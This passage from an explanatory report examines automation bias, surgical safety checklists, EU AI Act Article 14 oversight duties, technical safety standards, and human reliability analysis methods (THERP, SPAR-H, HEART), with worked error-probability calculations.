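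Holding people accountable for errors can also hide problems with their training. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews trusted their system when it misclassified a British and an American aircraft, and shot both down, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this to failures in the wider organisation as well as the crews' own errors, including training that put too little emphasis on checking the system.

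Practice with deliberate failures seems to work better than a warning that failures are possible. In flight simulator experiments that Stein describes, pilots said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did when one appeared. Training that includes such failures reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Bainbridge objected that staged failures would make operators stop trusting the system, but this applies less to simulators, where everyone expects things to go wrong. Doctors could practise similarly on old cases with planted errors, but none of the medical trials above tested this.

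A second reader helps only if they don't depend on the same advice. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. Two doctors who both see a scan on which the AI has marked nothing may overlook the same tumour, and each may assume the other has looked carefully. A second reader who examines the scan without the AI's output is a better check, but this takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

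### Reliance on AI in slow document review

Stein, a researcher at the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, argues that automation bias also threatens work with no time pressure. He focuses on nuclear regulators, who may spend months on a technical review and years on a licence. AI could summarise documents for them, check whether a design meets the rules, or flag anything unusual.

He accepts that slow review has advantages. Reviewers have time to think, several people examine the same application, and they must justify their conclusions in writing. But he expects reviewers to check less over the years if the AI is usually right. They may lose the ability to do the work without it, or copy its reasoning into their written justifications. When several people review the same document, each may assume that someone else has checked the AI's output.

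The argument is plausible, but it relies on evidence from other fields. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence, because regulators have barely begun to use AI in this way, and that most research on automation bias concerns decisions made in seconds or minutes. The experiments with teams and personal accountability didn't involve reviews lasting months. The Polish colonoscopy study looked for a change over months, but it concerned a visual skill and couldn't establish the cause.

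The weakest step may be assuming that trust builds the same way when people see few outputs. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting its first ten answers right. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten correct suggestions in one sitting, but a reviewer might need months to see ten important findings and could check each one thoroughly. However, a reviewer who skips those checks may not learn of an error for years, if at all, and would have no reason to become more careful.

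Stein mainly recommends that a qualified reviewer assess the most important safety questions before seeing the AI's conclusion. Because of the cost, he doesn't recommend this for every task. He also recommends regular reviews without AI, a named person responsible for each judgment, and links from every AI finding to the documents behind it. Regulators should record how often reviewers accept or change the AI's findings, and occasionally plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch. If regulators began these tests when they introduced the AI and repeated them every year, they could find out whether reviewers do become less careful.

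## What the surgical checklist and the EU oversight rule show about procedures and standards

Having a doctor judge a case before seeing the AI's advice is a procedure, a fixed set of steps that people must follow in a task. Organisations often respond to human error by writing procedures, and lawmakers and standards bodies do much the same on a larger scale. The evidence on whether this works is unusually good in surgery, because researchers have tested the same checklist in several countries. Deaths fell by nearly half in one study and barely changed in another.

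### Eight hospitals and a 19-item list

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Surgical teams using it pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause, they confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the count of sponges. They also introduce themselves by name, and the surgeon describes the critical steps ahead.

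*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterward, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers also recorded how often staff completed a set of six basic safety steps in full. The table shows four of the hospitals, which the study identifies only by number.

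| Hospital | All six steps done, before → after | Complications, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| Site 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| Site 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| Site 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| All eight | 34.2% → 56.7% | 11.0% → 7.0% |

Timely antibiotics probably explain part of the improvement at Site 5. Staff never completed all six steps for a patient, but the share of cases in which they gave antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The 40% fall in complications at Site 1 is harder to explain, because staff there already completed the six steps almost every time. Better teamwork might account for it, but so might chance or some other change at the hospital.

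Another possibility is the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that the result held whether or not an observer was in the room, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because the staff knew about the project either way.

### Ontario after the mandate

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences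 could be due to chance.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped develop the WHO checklist, disputed the study's value in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit, was done too soon after the mandate, and didn't measure whether teams actually used the list. He also described the checklist's introduction as weak, with no team training. Urbach and colleagues reported that 97 of the 101 hospitals did use some educational programme or other special measure, though the province didn't require formal team training. Their results were similar for longer and shorter study periods.

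Each side is partly right about the size of the effect. The study's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with its data, runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out anything like the halving seen in the eight hospitals, but not the 18% fall in deaths that Gawande cites from US veterans' hospitals, where staff had a day of team training. If the small drop in Ontario was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370 operations).

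In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a reply to their critics, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) observed that few had considered that the checklist itself might be less effective than the early studies suggested. Earlier research had found that far fewer than half of surgical deaths were avoidable even with perfect care. Urbach and colleagues called for randomised trials.

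*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, reports one such trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties one at a time, in random order, so that specialties still waiting could serve as a comparison.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | before and after | before and after | random order of introduction |
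| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 4,475 |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% | 1.6% → 1.0% |

The fall in deaths in Norway could be due to chance, but the fall in complications was too large for that. The figures in the table cover only operations in which staff used all three parts of the list. This could exaggerate the checklist's benefit, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies. When the researchers included every operation after the checklist was introduced, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points rather than 8.4, so skipping explains little of the fall. A bigger concern is that orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55% of the total during the trial. The benefit remained after statistical adjustment for this, but the trial randomised only five specialties.

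The checklist probably prevents complications in hospitals that put effort into introducing it. The idea that it halves deaths looks too optimistic, and the Ontario result suggests that a province can't count on even a modest benefit from mandating it.

### Situations the rule-writer did not foresee

One objection to procedures is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Dekker develops this objection in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), which contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest way to do a task, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it.

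Dekker argues that the former view puts people in a double bind. Others can blame them for failing to adapt if they follow a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or for breaking the rule if they depart from it and something goes wrong.

But a procedure can be useful without covering everything. Many errors recur in much the same form, such as giving an antibiotic late or leaving an internet connection open during a test of an AI model, and a fixed check suits these well. Some rules also direct people's attention without telling them what to do. In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), a two-part review of research on workplace safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys distinguish rules that set a goal, rules that prescribe a way of reaching a decision, and rules that prescribe an exact action.

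The surgical checklist mixes these types. The antibiotic item comes close to prescribing an action, but the surgeon's briefing only requires the team to discuss the difficult steps, whatever they are. Two companies setting up a test of an AI model could use the same mix. Besides checking the connection, each company could write down what it believes the other has configured, which might expose a misunderstanding that nobody had thought to include a check for.

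### Records that overstate what people did

To find out whether people follow a procedure, managers usually rely on records that those people fill in. Ontario hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a Danish study suggests that such records can be far from accurate.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the patients' electronic records. The records listed 89% of the checklist items as completed, but the video showed that staff had completed 47%.

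The gap depends partly on the standard, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse who silently checked a wristband got no credit. But the list is meant to make people say things aloud, so that the rest of the team can notice a mistake. The pause before the first cut has eight items and typically took about 40 seconds. The staff had agreed to be filmed, so they may have been more careful than usual.

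A measure of only whether the team had paused would have missed the problem, because both the video and the records showed that the team had carried out the first two pauses in every operation. Ontario's public figure was similarly crude, because a coordinator reported only whether the team had used the three-part checklist.

This is as much an argument for better measurement as against procedures. A hospital can, for example, review a random sample of videos. Such checks cost more than ticking a box, and staff may resent them. They also need protection from the incentives that distort the original records. A hospital that must publish its compliance rate has a reason to record 99%, whereas the nurses in the Norwegian trial recorded full use of the checklist in only 73% of operations.

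Higher compliance doesn't prove that a procedure works, either. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but not among the others. They attribute much of this difference to selection. Teams are less likely to finish a checklist when a patient arrives in critical condition, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not the team finishes it.

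### Rules that give way under pressure

People who follow a good rule at first may not keep following it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as inside three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

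A team may skip a check for a long time without causing harm. Suppose the check catches a serious error once in 500 operations. A team that skips it 100 times has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no harm, and will probably conclude that the check is unnecessary. Other safeguards can hide the risk further by catching errors that the skipped check would have caught. Rasmussen argued that several major accidents, including the Chernobyl disaster, followed this kind of gradual migration toward unsafe practice rather than a coincidence of unrelated failures.

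The operator in the factory example, who released flagged brackets without inspecting them, moved in this direction, as did Uber when it took the second person out of its test cars. Uber's managers changed the procedure themselves, so auditors checking whether drivers followed it would not have questioned the change.

Departures from a rule can also be improvements. Workers often find a quicker method that is just as safe, or discover that the official one doesn't work. Hale and Borys therefore recommend that organisations monitor how people actually work, regularly discuss departures from the rules with them, and then change either the practice or the rule. Rasmussen proposed making the safety boundary visible and giving people practice in working near it, rather than simply adding rules to keep them further from it.

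Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and leading patient safety researcher, argues in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that safety measures should reduce people's work, but that most have added to it. A classifier that raises fewer false alarms would help the overloaded bracket operator more than a stricter inspection rule would.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own names. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after other safeguards.

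The provider must make it possible for the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Under the EU rule, how much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

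A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second person helps less if both see the same misleading similarity score. ETS had a similar rule for its English test. The software produced an implausibly high number of flags, and the reviewers still upheld more than half of them.

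None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

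### Whether people can do what the law assumes

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green has made the best-known case against rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the person overseeing them when the algorithms fail.

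The evidence from medicine supports much of the first claim. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Awareness alone is probably a weak defence, and so is a stop button when an emergency lasts 1.2 seconds, as it did in Tempe.

Overseers can also introduce errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of those errors, or 20, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, or 19. The total falls from 50 errors to 49, and the organisation has paid for 1,000 reviews. An auditor who counted only the 20 corrections would think the oversight was working well.

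Gaube, Langer and colleagues, who met at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They accept that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control when people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. They try to work out what would make oversight effective, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The table compares conditions from their framework with the Act.

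| Condition for effective oversight | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable people with an assigned role | competence, training and authority | how to test their competence |
| Errors that overseers can detect | a design that lets them notice anomalies | what share of errors they must catch |
| Power to intervene | ability to override and stop the system | how much time they must have |
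| Time, resources and clear responsibilities | "necessary support" | staffing and workload |
| Less harm as a result | oversight that aims to reduce risk | how to measure its effect |

The Act covers every condition in some form, so it requires more than having a human in the loop. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors, even though providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance. A court or regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, but a provider could equally argue that a clear screen, a manual and a stop button are enough.

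Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next requires the person to detect wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, because the person corrects the errors and leaves the good outputs untouched. The reviewer of the 1,000 applications fits the description of the middle level but contributes almost nothing.

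Single decisions may also be the wrong focus for oversight. The framework adds a systemic layer, in which developers watch for patterns across many decisions and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, in which officials enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst with a month of decisions could notice that a system rejects older job applicants too often, which a person checking one application at a time could hardly do. Reviewing patterns answers part of Green's objection because it doesn't depend on someone paying attention to each case.

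Green would go further and reverse the burden of proof. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan. That seems right for uses such as border control, where the people affected can't choose another provider. It would be slow and expensive if applied to every high-risk system. A trial of overseers before launch also can't show how they will behave after a year of mostly correct outputs.

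### What technical standards specify

Laws such as the AI Act leave most technical detail to standards, documents in which experts agree on requirements or methods. A standard can require a process, such as reviewing labels, or a level of performance, such as no more than one wrong label in 100. An organisation can follow the required process and still produce a bad system, but it can meet a performance requirement only if someone can measure the result properly.

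IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, contains both kinds. Functional safety concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that are rarely needed, each level sets the allowed average probability that the function will fail when needed.

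| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

These figures are hard to prove by testing. To be 95% confident that a function fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

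The calculated probabilities mainly cover random hardware failures, such as a worn component. Errors in the specification or the software are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure every time. IEC 61508 addresses these by prescribing design, review and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels. Even a standard with precise numbers therefore relies largely on process to control human errors in design.

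A trained classifier fits this approach poorly, because nobody writes down the rules it follows, so reviewers can't check them line by line. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses using AI in safety functions and using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. It sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, existing safety standards can cover the technology; in the second, additional methods can fill the gaps; and in the third, no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance but contains no requirements that a company could claim to meet.

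ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. One part defines measures for properties such as accuracy and completeness, and others cover management and processes, including labelling. The series doesn't set one acceptable error rate for all datasets, which is sensible, because 1% of wrong labels might be harmless in a film recommender and dangerous in a brake inspection. Someone still has to choose the limit and the reference labels. If the reviewers at the factory also followed the 5 mm rule, the factory's data would score well on accuracy.

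ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct problems. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. A certificate is evidence that these processes exist and are in use, but it doesn't establish how often any particular model is wrong. Uber's self-driving unit, which had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, might have benefited from such a system. The benchmark makers whose expert reviewers missed so many faults already had a careful process, but they needed a better way to measure whether it worked.

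| Standard | Process | Measured performance | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | required methods for design, review and testing | failure probabilities, mainly for hardware | second edition 2010; revision begun |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | guidance only | none required | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | data management, including labelling | defines measures; users choose the limits | main parts 2024–2025 |
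| ISO/IEC 42001 | required management system, open to certification | organisations set and monitor their own objectives | 2023 |

Following one of these international standards does not automatically satisfy the AI Act. European standards bodies write harmonised standards for the Act at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

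The Commission requested these standards in 2023, on subjects including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and this delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management, which again concerns process. For Article 14, the standard on human oversight could matter more than the wording of the law. It could require providers only to document their oversight measures, or it could require them to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

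## Calculating the chance of a human error with THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

Planting known errors shows how many of them an overseer misses, but it requires a working system and someone to oversee it. Human reliability analysis (HRA) can give an estimate earlier. An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a typical human error probability (HEP) for each step, and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure. Engineers developed most of these methods for nuclear power stations, but the arithmetic works for any task that divides into steps.

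### Technicians who record repairs

*Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, a 2019 conference paper by Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, applied HRA to factory technicians. After repairing a machine, a technician writes up the symptoms, the cause and the fix. An AI tool trained on these records could suggest diagnoses for future breakdowns, but the records are full of misspellings, jargon and abbreviations. A growing number of companies therefore make technicians choose from drop-down menus of fixed categories.

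Users of these systems report that the menus clutter the screen and tempt them to pick "miscellaneous" and explain the details by hand. The researchers count this as a human error because software can't easily use the resulting record, even if everything in it is true. This is hard to reconcile with their decision to leave out deliberate violations, since a technician who picks "miscellaneous" to save time usually does so on purpose.

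The researchers began with a task analysis, which breaks the job into steps. Suppose a technician has fixed a leaking seal. He recalls the symptoms, such as low pressure and spilled hydraulic fluid, works out how they are connected, and decides what kind of fault it was. If the fault is routine, he already knows the right code and enters it. Otherwise he has to translate his diagnosis into the database's terms and look for a matching category on the screen. If none fits, he keeps trying, and if he runs out of time, he types a free-text note.

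The researchers then listed nine "unsafe acts", or errors that could happen at particular steps. In Reason's terms, two are slips or lapses, three are rule-based mistakes and four are knowledge-based mistakes.

| Step | Unsafe act | Base probability | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall symptoms | doesn't observe every relevant symptom | 0.003 | better contact between machine operators and technicians |
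| Recall symptoms | forgets important symptoms | 0.01 | time set aside during the day for data entry |
| Link causes; translate the diagnosis | doesn't know enough about how the machine works | 0.2 | reference material on the machine's design |
| Classify the fault | has never met a fault like this one | 0.03 | a "buddy system" for new machines and new staff |
| Classify the fault | picks irrelevant features or the wrong type of fault | 0.2 | encouragement to explain the diagnosis and add detail when unsure |
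| Translate the diagnosis | misunderstands what the database is for | 0.01 | an interface that needs little training |
| Choose a category | finds no suitable code | 0.03 | menus that ask only for the necessary level of detail |
| Choose a category | chooses the wrong code | 0.0005 | technicians' feedback on the interface; a buddy system |
| Search the menus | gives up too early | 0.003 | thoroughness that matches the detail the database needs |

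Twelve performance shaping factors (PSFs) make these acts more or less likely. They include the technician's experience, training and computer skills, the time available, the delay between the repair and the paperwork, and the design of the screen. Each act has its own factors. For example, a technician is more likely to give up a search when time is short or the menus are hard to navigate.

Sexton and colleagues took the probabilities from the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998. CREAM has a fixed list of failures, such as a faulty diagnosis or a missed action, each with a base probability. The researchers matched every unsafe act to the closest failure on the list. A full estimate would multiply each base probability by a score for every relevant PSF. They stopped before that step because setting the scores would have required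 surveys and an analysis of real work orders. They present the calculation as an illustration and quote Hollnagel's own view that CREAM is obsolete.

The highest base probability, 0.2, is for errors in understanding the machine or the fault, which happen before the technician opens a menu. The researchers leave most of the responsibility for these errors to the maintenance department and concentrate on data entry. Their most ambitious suggestion is to let technicians attach their own keywords to a record instead of searching for an official category, and have software group the keywords. They think this could eliminate the risk from that part of the task, but say it needs more research.

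Some of the other figures look doubtful. The value for choosing the wrong code, one error in 2,000 attempts, is CREAM's figure for acting on the wrong object. It probably suits an operator who reaches for the wrong switch better than a technician who doesn't understand the categories. The 0.003 for giving up a search also looks too low given users' reports about "miscellaneous", although a full analysis might have raised it to account for time pressure and a cluttered screen.

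The paper doesn't combine the steps into one probability, but its formula allows a rough attempt. CREAM uses the most probable failure at each step, which gives 0.01, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.03 and 0.003 for the six steps of a record that isn't routine. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.8³ × 0.97 × 0.997 ≈ 0.51.

But two of the three values of 0.2 represent the same gap in the technician's knowledge, which affects both his diagnosis and his translation of it. If a technician with this gap always makes both errors, and one without it makes neither, the two values should be counted as one, which gives a result of about 0.39.

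Sexton and colleagues did not check any of their estimates against errors in records. They point out that the base probabilities came from experts and earlier methods and were developed for a different kind of work, and that the figures need to be validated before they influence policy much. The study's list of errors and remedies is therefore more useful than its numbers. A manager could act on most of the last column without knowing whether technicians forget a symptom once in 100 records or once in 20.

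### Task steps and event trees in THERP

The best-known method for calculating an HEP is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983. The handbook has 27 tables of error probabilities for tasks such as reading a meter, following written instructions or checking someone else's work.

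According to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), the data came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimates. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's persistent limitations.

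In a hypothetical example of the method, an engineer has to disconnect a machine from the internet before a cybersecurity test of an AI model. Following a written list, she must block outgoing traffic (step A) and unplug a second network cable (step B). If she omits either step, the model can reach the internet.

The analyst draws these steps as an event tree, a diagram that splits into success and failure at each step. By convention, small letters stand for success and capitals for failure. The engineer can fail by omitting step A, or by doing step A and omitting step B, which the analyst writes as aB.

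The analyst next finds the table entry closest to each step. Suppose the entry for omitting an item from a written list is 0.003, with an error factor of 3. The 0.003 is the nominal HEP, or starting value. Dividing and multiplying it by the error factor gives a range from 0.001 to 0.009, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

The nominal HEP assumes ordinary conditions, so the analyst multiplies it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. If a tight deadline doubles it, the basic HEP is 0.006 for each step. The chance that the connection stays open is the sum of the two failure paths:

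0.006 + 0.994 × 0.006 ≈ 0.012.

THERP also allows for recovery, in which a person or a device catches an error before it does harm. If a colleague checks the machine but misses 10% of open connections, the chance of starting the test with one falls to 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.0012, or about one test in 800.

The last stage is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs within reason to see how much the result changes. For example, doubling the colleague's miss rate doubles the result, so it would be worth finding out how well he checks. Kelly and Boring warn that analysts often misapply THERP by picking one probability for a whole task without modelling the steps. An analyst who did that here couldn't tell whether the engineer needed a better list or a better check.

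The same arithmetic can be used to compare two designs, even if the inputs are uncertain. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their numbers were adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

### Five levels of dependence

If the engineer has wrongly told his colleague that the machine is already offline, the colleague may only glance at the settings and so be less likely to catch the error. THERP handles this dependence with five equations. They give the probability that the second person fails once the first has failed, based on N, the probability that the second person fails when the two are independent.

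| Dependence | Probability of second failure | Colleague who misses 10% on his own | Open connections per 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 10% | 12 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 27 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 66 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 120 |

The equations move the probability from N towards 1, by one-twentieth of the distance for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate and one-half for high. The choice of level therefore matters most when the second person is very reliable. Low dependence raises a miss rate from 0.1% to 5.1%, about 51 times as high, but from 30% only to 33.5%.

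Kelly and Boring explain that stress can raise the error rates on two tasks without changing the dependence between them. If a deadline doubles the miss rates of both the engineer and her colleague, that increase belongs in the basic HEPs. The deadline also creates dependence if it changes how they work together, for instance if he accepts her word because he is in a hurry. A first failure can make a second one less likely if it sets off an alarm and people take more care.

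An analyst who ignores dependence can get an absurdly low result by adding checkers. If four colleagues each missed the error 10% of the time, independently of one another, the engineer's machine would stay connected in only about one test in 800,000. That is a lower rate than Kelly and Boring give for exceptionally good human performance, which they put at one error in 10,000 to 100,000 attempts. They put ordinary performance at one in 100 to 1,000. An automatic attempt to reach an outside address is a better second check than another colleague, because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the machine. If it missed an open connection 1% of the time, adding it alone would leave the machine connected in about one test in 8,000.

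### Two starting values and eight factors in SPAR-H

Looking up every step in THERP's 27 tables takes a long time. The NRC's SPAR-H method, published in 2005, replaces the tables with two starting values. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and 0.001 for an action, such as starting it. If a task involves both, the analyst adds the two results.

The analyst then rates eight PSFs and multiplies the nominal HEP by a number for each:

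- available time;
- stress;
- complexity;
- experience and training;
- procedures;
- ergonomics, including the interface;
- fitness for duty;
- work processes.

A favourable rating can lower the estimate. The table shows the effect of available time if everything else is normal.

| Available time | Multiplier | Diagnosis | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate | none; failure is certain | 1 | 1 |
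| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Kelly and Boring give the example of a crew that must restore a reactor's service water. The crew has just enough time (multiplier 10), is under high stress (2) and faces a very complex task (5). The diagnosis is easy, so only the action counts, and the HEP is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

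If the same conditions applied to a diagnosis, the product would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure, which is too pessimistic for a task that the crew has time to complete. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable PSFs. If N is the nominal HEP and M is the product of the multipliers, the corrected value is

N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1).

For the diagnosis, this gives 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.50. For the action, it gives 0.09, which is close to the uncorrected figure.

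SPAR-H uses THERP's five levels of dependence and has a simple method for choosing between them, in which the analyst asks whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew gets new information in between. NRC guidance adds a final step that sets a minimum error probability, so that a long series of favourable ratings can't produce an unrealistically low one.

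These four questions make sense for a control room but could mislead an analyst studying data labelling. Two labellers who work in different cities in different weeks would look almost independent, but if both follow the factory's 5 mm rule, they make the same errors. The analyst would need to add a question about shared instructions.

### HEART and a hurried labeller

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, is another quick method. It starts from a short list of generic tasks and a longer list of error-producing conditions, HEART's name for PSFs that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

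HEP = G × [(M₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

where G is the probability for the generic task, each M is a maximum multiplier, and each p is the proportion that applies. If p is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If p is 1, the bracket equals the full multiplier.

Labelling photos of brackets resembles HEART's routine, highly practised and rapid task that needs relatively little skill, which has an HEP of 0.02. Suppose that the labeller has a tight quota and that few people check his work. HEART gives a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors a maximum multiplier of 11, and little or no independent checking a multiplier of 3. If the analyst judges that the proportions are 0.1 for time and 0.5 for checking, the result is

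0.02 × [(11 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] × [(3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1] = 0.02 × 2 × 2 = 0.08,

or 800 wrong labels in 10,000.

The 0.02, the 11 and the 3 come from HEART, but the proportions in this example are assumptions, and they determine most of the result. The next table changes only the proportions.

| Proportion for time shortage | No checking problem (0) | Half the maximum (0.5) | Full maximum (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
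| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Two analysts who agree that the labeller is somewhat rushed could easily choose 0.1 and 0.3, and their estimates would differ by a factor of two. The extremes differ by a factor of 33. Adding a third condition with a multiplier of 3 to the bottom right-hand case would give 1.98, so the analyst has to cap the probability at 1.

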